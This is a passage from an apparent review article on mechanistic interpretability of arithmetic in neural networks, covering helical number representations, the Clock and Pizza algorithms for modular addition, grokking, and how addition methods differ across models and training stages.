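| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The calculation on each circle doesn't depend on the others, so the method involves no carrying. It closely resembles the earlier method, which added remainders after division by 8 and 25.

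To test whether the model uses this helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, say 12+59 instead of 36+59. They then replaced the activation at that number's position with the vector that the fitted helix gives for 36, and measured how much the logit of 95 rose. Averaged over 100 pairs of problems, the helix raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A standard statistical summary that also used nine dimensions raised it by up to 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The nine-dimensional helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses about a number when it adds.

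The statistical summary did better than the helix on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so the vectors probably contain structure that the helix misses and that matters for those tasks.

A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copies the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 read it and raise the logit of the answer. The researchers inferred the MLPs' roles from how well their outputs fit the sum's helix and how directly those outputs affect the logits. Across layers 14 to 18, the fit improves and the outputs affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and the effect on the logits becomes more direct.

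They also looked at individual neurons. When they kept only 1% of GPT-J's neurons intact and replaced the rest with their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with the first number, the second number and the sum, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with waves fitted to them, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their original performance.

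Kantamneni and Tegmark identify the whole procedure with the Clock, a method of adding angles that earlier work had found in small networks. Their evidence covers the helices that go into layers 14 to 18 and the one that comes out, but they could not isolate the trigonometric calculation in between. Their results show only that the procedure is "Clock-like", and another method of combining the circles might fit them too.

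Most of this detail comes from GPT-J, which answered 80.5% of the 10,000 two-number problems correctly. Pythia-6.9B answered 77.2% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%, and both also have helical representations of the inputs and the sum. The helix for the sum has less causal effect in Llama, which the researchers suspect has to do with the design of its MLPs. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together. A neuron that favours even results would fit both their account and the bag-of-heuristics account, so the two may be less opposed than the papers' titles make them sound.

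### Six months after August

A model can have circles in its activations without calculating with them. The clearest example involves months. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Small networks trained on modular addition, where counting starts again at 0 after a fixed number, calculate with circles of this kind. These findings suggested that a language model might answer "what month is six months after August?" by starting at August and going halfway round the circle to February. This would be addition modulo 12, and the model would never compute 8 + 6 = 14.

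Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Both methods give the same answers, but an experimenter can check for one difference inside the network. A circle of twelve months has one place for March, whereas a method that adds first has to distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15 until it converts both to March.

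The researchers tested the model on adding to months, weekdays and hours of the day, as well as on ordinary sums up to 100+100. When the amount added was no more than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most of the errors were on questions where the count passes the end of the cycle, such as which month is two months after December.

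To find where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers searched each layer for a small set of directions in the activations that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. They trained the search so that swapping only this part between two prompts changes the answer as it should. For example, if October from "six months after October" replaces April in "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the resulting month began to work. This MLP therefore combines the two inputs. It does the same for weekdays, hours and plain sums, though the researchers ran a separate search for each task.

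The researchers didn't find the circle of months in the place where this happens. They found it at the position of the word "August" in many layers, but at the last position, where the model forms the answer, it didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. This is evidence against addition modulo 12, though a probe can miss a circle that is there.

Patching gave stronger evidence. The researchers took the part of the activations that represents the result of "six months after August" and put it into an ordinary sum such as $a+b=$. The model then tended to answer 14, though it should have answered 2 or February if it had already counted past December back to February. Patches from month questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. The patch never made the model output a month. Patching in the opposite direction, from "6+8=" into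 a month question, tended to produce February, and for months this worked about as reliably as the model answers such questions without a patch.

The result in layer 18 distinguishes 3 from 15, but the model answers "March" in both cases, so the output doesn't show which number came before it. The column totals in the twenty-state adding machine are lost in much the same way. The patching rules out a method that has only a remainder modulo 12 at this stage. It doesn't quite prove that every answer comes from a sum, because the expected number appeared in only a little over 60% of the patches, and this count includes cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers think this "echo" occurs because month questions never require a hundreds digit, so the patch leaves it undetermined.

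The patches also showed that the model can add correctly and still give a wrong answer. For example, it may name the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. October is month 10, so the total is 30 and the right answer is June. When the researchers patched the results of such wrongly answered questions into ordinary sums, the correct total came out in 63% of the interventions. On those questions, the model had added correctly but made a mistake when it turned the total into a month. Someone who saw only the wrong month might well conclude that the model couldn't work out 10+20 in this setting, which would be false for many of the questions.

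The model computes sums using Fourier features. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition for every period from 1 to 150 and could reliably recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers, and none matches the cycle of months, weekdays or hours. Goodfire, the company behind the study, works through 6+8 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. On the circle with period 2, both numbers are at 0, and so is the sum. On the circle with period 5, they are at 1 and 3, which gives 4. On the circle with period 10, 6 and 8 give 14, which is position 4. Together with the larger circles, these positions identify 14.

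Researchers can use the same probes to steer the model's answers. For "four months after March" the total is 7, so the correct answer is July. When the researchers moved the activations to the positions for 6 on each circle, the model tended to output June. But to get this effect they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason. The exchanges between prompts don't have this weakness, because they use activations the model produced itself.

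Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, do most of the adding there. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. This smaller drop came mainly from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably misses some neurons with long periods. Sixteen of the 28 also matter for months and fifteen for weekdays. Goodfire suggests that training encourages this reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters for all its abilities.

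The neurons fall into groups, each of which responds to its inputs with a certain period and writes to the circle with the same period, so that its neurons together point to one position on that circle. Two neurons distinguish only odd from even. When the researchers removed just these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. This helps to explain why the model needs small circles even though a circle of 100 could in principle identify every number below 100. Neighbouring numbers are less than four degrees apart on the large circle and easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of two.

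The researchers also partly explained how a network combines its two inputs, which the work on GPT-J left open. In Llama's gated MLPs, each neuron computes two quantities from its input and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number of steps to add. For example, one neuron multiplies a signal for hours divisible by five by a signal for step counts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The two inputs are less clearly separated on ordinary sums, where both quantities in every neuron depend on both numbers. The researchers didn't trace how the later layers turn 14 into February, and they caution against assuming that other models work the same way.

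### One digit at a time

A model could also split up a sum by the digits of the answer. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 whose activations depend mainly on the digits in one column. Both models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so their tokenization doesn't force them to treat the digits separately.

In one example, the model was given 347+231, which is 578. The researchers patched in activations from 261+512, which is 773, but only for the neurons they had assigned to the units. The model answered 573, taking the first two digits from the first sum and the last from the second. In the smaller Llama 3, such patches changed only the intended digit of an addition in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.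 About 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of the smaller model belonged to one of the groups, so this is a much coarser division than the 28 neurons in the calendar study.

The researchers had chosen the neurons using sums without carries, and examined carries separately. They patched the units neurons from 347+415, where 7+5 gives 12, into 347+231. If these neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have been 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which suggests that the carry comes from somewhere else in the network, though they didn't establish where.

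Baeumel and colleagues also found neurons that closely resemble the heuristics described above, and these tended to be in the expected group. A neuron that favours results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results was in the units group. This was a small check by eye, but it suggests that some of the rules that seem unrelated are organised by digit position.

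The researchers found a different pattern in Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. In the forward pass that produces the first digit of a three-digit answer, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller and shorter-lived group for the tens, and none for the units. The model does not have to compute the units digit yet, because it will write that digit in a later forward pass. The tens may already matter because they can produce a carry into the hundreds.

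## Why can two networks trained on the same sums use different methods?

Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-J differ in size, training text and tokenization, so it is hard to say why one of them adds differently from another. Small networks trained only on addition are easier to compare, because researchers can train hundreds of them on the same problems, change one setting at a time and see how the method changes.

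Most of this work uses modular addition. With a modulus of 59, counting returns to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 comes to 70 − 59 = 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 such problems. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 80% of them and tested the networks on the rest. They discarded every network that got any test problem wrong, so nobody could tell the remaining ones apart by their answers. Yet these networks used at least two methods internally, the Clock and the Pizza.

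### Adding angles or averaging points

Both methods start from the network's embeddings, the vectors that stand for the input numbers. Training places these vectors on a circle, with the number $a$ at

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

The whole number $k$ determines how far apart successive numbers are. If $k=1$, they go round in order, like the hours on a 59-hour clock.

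The Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the addition formulas from trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. The result is the point for $a+b$, and a total above 58 simply goes round past 0. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit that depends on how well the point for $c$ lines up with this result:

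$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The Pizza doesn't multiply the inputs. It takes the point halfway between them, which works out as

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The bracket gives a direction at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front gives the distance from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. The lines for the 59 answers divide the disc into thin slices, hence the name.

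To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, whichever side of the centre it falls. It can do this with absolute values, because for any angle $t$

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

If the network subtracts the size of the midpoint's vertical coordinate from the size of its horizontal one, it doubles the half-angle and ignores the side. Doing the same with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, make absolute values easy, since $|x| = \max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The logit is then approximately

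$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

With only two axes, the approximation is rough, giving 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5 degrees. Trained networks can use more axes. In one network that Zhong and colleagues traced down to its weights, 44 neurons were used for a single circle, and their combined output followed the wave closely.

The Pizza's logit is the Clock's multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the inputs. Take $k=1$ and two problems with the answer 51. The first is 55 + 55 = 110, which becomes 51 after subtracting 59. The second is 40 + 11.

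| Inputs | Difference | Clock logit for 51 | Pizza logit for 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 55 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 and 11 | 29 | 1 | 0.027 |

On a circle of 59, the numbers 40 and 11 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is almost at the centre. Both methods still choose 51 for both problems, because the factor shrinks the logits of all candidates by the same proportion. In the Clock, the logit for 51 is 0.0057 above those for the next-highest candidates, 50 and 52, on both problems. The Pizza has the same margin for 55 + 55, but its margin for 40 + 11 is only 0.00015, which a little noise inside the network could reverse.

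### Two tests

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that differ in their attention step. Normally this step weights the information from each position by amounts that depend on the inputs, which lets the network multiply one input by another. In one network, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the step could only add the embeddings together. They used this network as their example of a Pizza network and the one with normal attention as their example of a Clock network.

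Their first test, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the network treats its two inputs. For a given logit, the gradient with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. The test compares the gradients for $a$ and $b$ using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then averages the result over many combinations of inputs and candidate answers. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$'s embedding depends on $b$'s.

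The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%, which is still well above the zero expected of an ideal Clock. Differentiating the pure Clock formula gives two gradients separated by the angle $w(a-b)$, and the cosine of that angle averages to zero over all pairs.

The second test, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit $L$ of the correct answer. It groups the problems by the difference $d$ between their inputs, measures the spread of $L$ within each group as a standard deviation, and divides the average by the spread over all problems:

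$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \operatorname{std}(L \text{ for inputs that differ by } d)}{\operatorname{std}(L \text{ for all inputs})}$$

If $L$ depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza formula, it doesn't vary within a group and $q$ is 0. If the difference doesn't matter, $q$ is close to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues consider scores from 0 to 0.4 typical of the Pizza and scores from 0.4 to 1 typical of the Clock.

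The Clock formula doesn't quite predict the Clock network's result. The formula gives every correct answer the same logit, but in the real network this logit varied with $a+b$. The researchers suspect that the step that turns the summed angle into an answer is imperfect.

An outsider could run the second test without seeing any weights or activations. They wouldn't need raw logits either if the provider released the probabilities of all 59 candidates. A candidate's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every candidate on that problem. Both formulas average to zero over the 59 candidates, so subtracting the average log-probability removes the constant. Richer outputs can therefore distinguish two methods that give identical answers, if somebody has already worked out what each method predicts.

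However, the test doesn't identify a single circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric function built linearly from the sines and cosines of the two inputs contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. They therefore define the Pizza by its output pattern rather than by the exact steps that produce it. A low score suggests that a network combines its inputs by adding them first, but it doesn't show how the network then computes the answer.

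### Several circles at once

Real networks rarely rely on one circle. The Pizza network had three main ones, with $k$ equal to 17, 3 and 44. When the researchers kept only one circle in its embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%. The Clock network got every problem right with three circles.

The Pizza benefits from extra circles because each has different weak pairs. Numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite on the circle with $k=17$. For $k=3$ the difference is 10, and for $k=44$ it is only 2. The pair 40 and 11, which gave a factor of 0.027 on the simple circle, has factors of about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 on these three, so two circles give a clear signal where the third gives almost none. The extra circles also help to separate the right answer from wrong ones, since a candidate next to it on one circle is usually further away on another.

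The researchers also found a companion for each main circle, arranged so that pairs nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the companion. The companions matter more early in training than in the finished network, where they contribute little.

The network also does a second kind of averaging, within each circle. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with 512 hidden neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency (one value of $k$), and its weights follow a cosine wave with its own starting angle, or phase. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread almost evenly round the circle, so much of the noise cancels when the network adds up their outputs.

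The calculation is short if the neurons square their inputs, as in the version that He and colleagues use for their theory. Let a neuron with phase $\phi$ receive $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)$, square it, and push each candidate $c$ by the result times $\cos(wc+2\phi)$. The doubled phase is what the researchers found in trained networks. Averaging over all phases gives

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

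This is the Pizza formula with its first factor squared. So two networks can have the same weak pairs even though one uses absolute values and the other uses squares.

### What decides the method

To find out what makes a network learn one method or the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, which sets the mix of normal and fixed attention. At 0 all the attention weights are fixed, and at 1 attention works normally. They trained many one-layer networks at rates between the two and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza at low rates to Clock at high ones.

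The change comes at a higher attention rate in wider networks, which have longer vectors. The researchers argue that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number, so wider networks rely more on the linear layers, which favour the Pizza. This suggested that a very wide network might learn the Pizza even with normal attention. They trained networks of width 1,024 and, "after several tries", obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. The need for several tries suggests that the method depends on the random starting weights as well as the design and the data.

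He et al. explain part of what these starting weights do. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. A frequency that starts out strong, with its input and output phases well aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism. It explains how chance determines which circles a network uses, but not why the network then adds angles or averages points.

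How the two embeddings enter the network also matters. In simpler networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues either added the embeddings or joined them end to end in one longer vector. Joining them produced much higher distance irrelevance and more networks without circles, although the training problems were the same.

*Beyond Neural Collapse*, by Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), offers a theory of why circles appear, based on weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights. With a modulus of 97, keeping all the answers equally far apart takes 96 dimensions, whereas a circle takes two. In their analysis, the equal-distance arrangement improves the training score by an amount that stays bounded as the number of answers grows, while the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to that number. If weight decay is strong enough, the circle is the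 better solution overall. The analysis concerns a single circle, so it doesn't explain why networks use several.

Not all networks develop circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues used a fairly strict criterion for circularity, and among their transformers with perfect test accuracy, only 34.31% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met it. Others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves in three dimensions, and the researchers left the methods these networks use for later study. The sharp change from Pizza to Clock therefore describes a minority of the successful networks.

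### Is it one method after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors. The earlier method, which added remainders after division by 8 and 25, relied on this theorem. But 59 is prime, so it can't be split into such factors.

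The approximate version replaces exact remainders with neighbourhoods on a circle, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. On the circle with $k=17$, moving to the next position changes the number by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. The numbers within two steps of 51 are therefore 37, 44, 51, 58 and 6. On the circle with $k=3$, each step changes the number by 20, so the numbers within two steps are 11, 31, 51, 12 and 32. Only 51 is in both lists. A real neuron responds to a wider arc, most strongly near the middle, so the network adds up many graded responses instead of comparing lists.

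They show mathematically that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. Their main prediction about neurons is that each one in the first layer adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted waves, and the networks still answered every problem correctly. Networks trained with a modulus of 66, which is not prime, also preferred frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

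In a follow-up by largely the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treated each problem as a point whose coordinates are the total inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency. In a pure Clock, problems with the same answer would share a point, and the points would form a circle. In a pure Pizza, the points would spread over a disc. The researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks and found a disc in both, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions.

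Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In networks with either normal or fixed attention, most neurons responded most strongly when the inputs were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Only networks that placed the embeddings end to end looked clearly different. Their points lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the positions of the two inputs separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

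This seems stronger than their evidence allows. They repeated both earlier tests, and for gradient symmetricity they checked all of the roughly 205,000 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither test always separated normal from fixed attention, but the two groups' average scores differed considerably, especially for gradient symmetricity. They also found that a few neurons in the normal-attention networks contain an additional term that depends on the sum itself, as the Clock requires. This small component adds little to the total variation, but it could matter for pairs whose midpoints are near the centre of the disc, where the rest of the signal is weakest. This might explain how a network that contains a disc can score 0.85 for distance irrelevance, though nobody appears to have tested it.

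These results weaken the case for two cleanly separated methods. A network with normal attention may lie anywhere between the two formulas, as the score of 33.36% had already suggested. The results also matter to anyone who can see only a model's outputs, because distance irrelevance, which needs only outputs, separated the two designs less well than gradient symmetricity, which needs access to the network. They also weaken the comparison of GPT-J's addition with the Clock, since the Clock may be rare even in the small networks that inspired the comparison.

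### The same at which level?

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same method. McCracken and colleagues allow that different circuits can implement their abstract algorithm, just as programmers can write one search procedure with different data structures. They also observe that researchers who ask whether networks converge on the same solution have not agreed on a level of description for comparing them.

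The paper that proposes the approximate Chinese Remainder account places it at the computational level of Marr's scheme. That seems too high, because that level covers only what the networks do, which is to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. The account describes how they do it, using several circles and combining partial evidence from each, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. The Clock and Pizza formulas are more detailed descriptions at the same level.

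A description of a method can also be so general that different networks are almost certain to fit it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all their networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in how they divide it into steps. But once the numbers are on circles, every pair of inputs is a point on a torus and every answer is a point on a circle, so this map is modular addition. Any network that starts from such circles and adds correctly must compute it in some form. Asking which method a network uses means asking how it divides the map into steps.

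Two networks can also differ when they use the same formulas. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the algorithm from the circuit, which here means how the neurons carry it out. The researchers trained networks to add with a modulus of 31, using 256 neurons in the layer they studied. With a standard training rule, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When the researchers equalised the size of the learning signal that each neuron received, the figure rose to about 254. Checks on the frequencies and logits showed the same wave-based procedure in both cases. Test accuracy was 99.8% with the standard rule and 97.6% with equalised signals.

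Whether these two networks use the same method depends on the purpose of the comparison. The procedure they share may be enough to predict which answer has the highest logit, but it isn't enough to predict the effects of damage. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were less impaired when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Those that concentrated it in fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards, largely by using neurons that had played little part in addition.

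Even under Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, whether two networks use the same method depends on the level of description, because someone still has to choose which internal states count. The networks with 154 and 254 active neurons may be equivalent if those states are positions on circles, but they are not if the states are the activations of individual neurons. The question has no definite answer until the level is fixed, and after that evidence can help answer it.

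The choice of level needn't be arbitrary, because descriptions at different levels predict different things. The approximate Chinese Remainder account predicts roughly how many circles a network needs as the modulus grows, but not that 40 + 11 should have a smaller margin than 55 + 55. The Pizza formula does predict that, and someone with access to the logits can check it. The difference between 154 and 254 neurons may not show clearly in the answers until someone deletes some of the neurons or trains the network on another task.

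## Do different versions of one model add in the same way?

A language model's name usually covers more than one network. Developers save copies during training, release the model in several sizes and train it further for particular uses. They may also connect a finished copy to a calculator. Researchers usually trace addition in only one version, which doesn't show whether the others add in the same way.

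### During training

Small networks show most clearly how a method can change during training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had presumably memorised its answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

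Nanda and colleagues traced the finished network and found that it used the Clock, with five circles. They then looked for this method in earlier copies. In one test, they removed every wave except those belonging to the five circles, to see how well the general method worked by itself. In another, they removed only the five circles' waves, to see how well the network performed without that method. Both results changed steadily before the jump.

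They concluded that the network first memorises the training sums, then builds the general method while the memorised answers are still in place, and finally loses the memorised answers through weight decay. Accuracy on new sums jumps only in this last phase. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers act as noise that badly hampers the general method.

Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation in which the two methods compete and weight decay favours the one that gets the training sums right with smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted that a network can return to memorising if researchers train it further on too few sums.

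An outsider who tested the model only on the training sums would see a perfect score both before and after the change. Testing it on other sums would reveal the change, but late, because the general method was already developing while the score on those sums was still poor. Outsiders also rarely know which sums a language model was trained on.

A half-trained network is easier to recognise when there are too many sums to memorise. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on about 320,000 of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. The networks learned the units digit much faster than the others, and progress was most erratic on sums where one carry sets off another. Someone comparing copies from different stages of training could probably see this pattern in which digits each copy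 got wrong.

Researchers have found no such change of method in Pythia-6.9B, the language model they have followed most closely. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of it from every 10,000 training steps, starting at step 23,000 and ending with the last at 143,000. The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the ones already in place accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed to accuracy. The switching-off tests gave the same result at every stage, so a bag of heuristics seems to have been the main method throughout.

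However, the study began with the copy from step 23,000 because it was the earliest one that did arithmetic well. By then the model had been trained on about 48 billion tokens, and the study can't rule out an earlier phase in which the model memorised a few common sums.

The parts that carry out a method can change even if the method doesn't. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. As heads like this one lost their function, others took over. The model's performance barely changed, and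 the researchers' measures of the overall procedure stayed fairly steady.

### Larger models and other families

Tigges and colleagues found that models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed this task by much the same procedure, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used. They studied only the Pythia family, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Addition could easily be such a task, since several quite different methods exist for it.

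The evidence on addition is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in four models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the largest of the four. But Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps worked only about half as often in that model as in the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model may separate the digits of a sum less cleanly, or the team's method of choosing neurons may suit it less well.

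Models also differ in where the answer appears. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), probes could read the result of a calculation almost perfectly from the upper layers of three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They could also read it with significant accuracy from the middle layers, but only in Phi-3-Mini.

A comparison on ordinary text shows that two models can have similar outputs even when the predictions taken from their earlier layers differ. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) had Pythia-160M and GPT-2 predict the last words of sentences. The two models' final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then applied each model's output step to its earlier layers to see what it would have predicted there. In Pythia, the probabilities of likely words grew gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 they changed sharply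 just before the end. The final probabilities don't reveal this difference. It doesn't prove that the models use different methods, though, because part of it may come from how well the output step works on earlier layers.

### Alike in their numbers

Separately trained models represent numbers in very similar ways. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 series. A probe designed for wave-like representations identified numbers left out of its training with very high accuracy in nearly every model. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight models from these series all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies.

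The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the wave pattern. Kadlčík and colleagues also measured how often the OLMo 2 models made mistakes with numbers below 500 in addition and below 1,000 in subtraction:

| Model | Errors in addition | Errors in subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |

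Someone who saw only this table would think the 32B model slightly better than the 13B at addition and slightly worse at subtraction, and would have no reason to suspect that it stores numbers differently. The probe examined only the embeddings, so the 32B model might still build waves in later layers. Štefánik and colleagues didn't retest the exception because they lacked the hardware for models above 30 billion parameters.

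Agreement on frequencies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same frequencies appear even in a table of counts, which can't add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They also found them in simple word embeddings and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, where they presumably appear because people write round numbers so often.

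They then tested whether a network could use the waves. A transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. A probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It did no better than guessing on the LSTM's embeddings, even though the wave with period 10 was stronger in them.

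The reason is that the strength of a wave depends only on averages. Group the $N$ numbers by their remainder $r$ after division by $T$, let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of each group and $\mu$ the average of them all. The total strength $\Phi_T$ of the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers is then given by

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

Suppose a network represented each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 6 would average 10.5 and numbers ending in 5 would average 9.5, so a Fourier transform would show a clear wave with period 10. But ten numbers, one for each last digit, would be represented by 9, including 36, 45 and 54. The representations of numbers with different last digits would overlap so much that the wave would be nearly useless for finding the last digit.

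A model can learn the waves even from text that has lost most of its meaning. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common it was. The transformer trained on this text still had the waves, but the probe did no better than chance. The last digit became readable only when the network learned which words and other numbers each number tends to appear with. Existing language models do have this more useful structure. In those that Fu and colleagues tested, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

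Training on sums alone can also produce readable remainders, if the sums force a network to work with remainders. When a nine-digit number is split into three tokens of three digits, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. All the networks trained on such sums developed readable remainders. When the answers were below 1,000 and fit in one token, the representations varied with the training rule and the random starting weights.

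Even models that share a readable representation of numbers can add in different ways. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, are different methods that both start from numbers on circles. Finding the same circles in two language models therefore shows only that they represent numbers similarly, and one may still add angles while the other relies on a bag of heuristics.

### After fine-tuning

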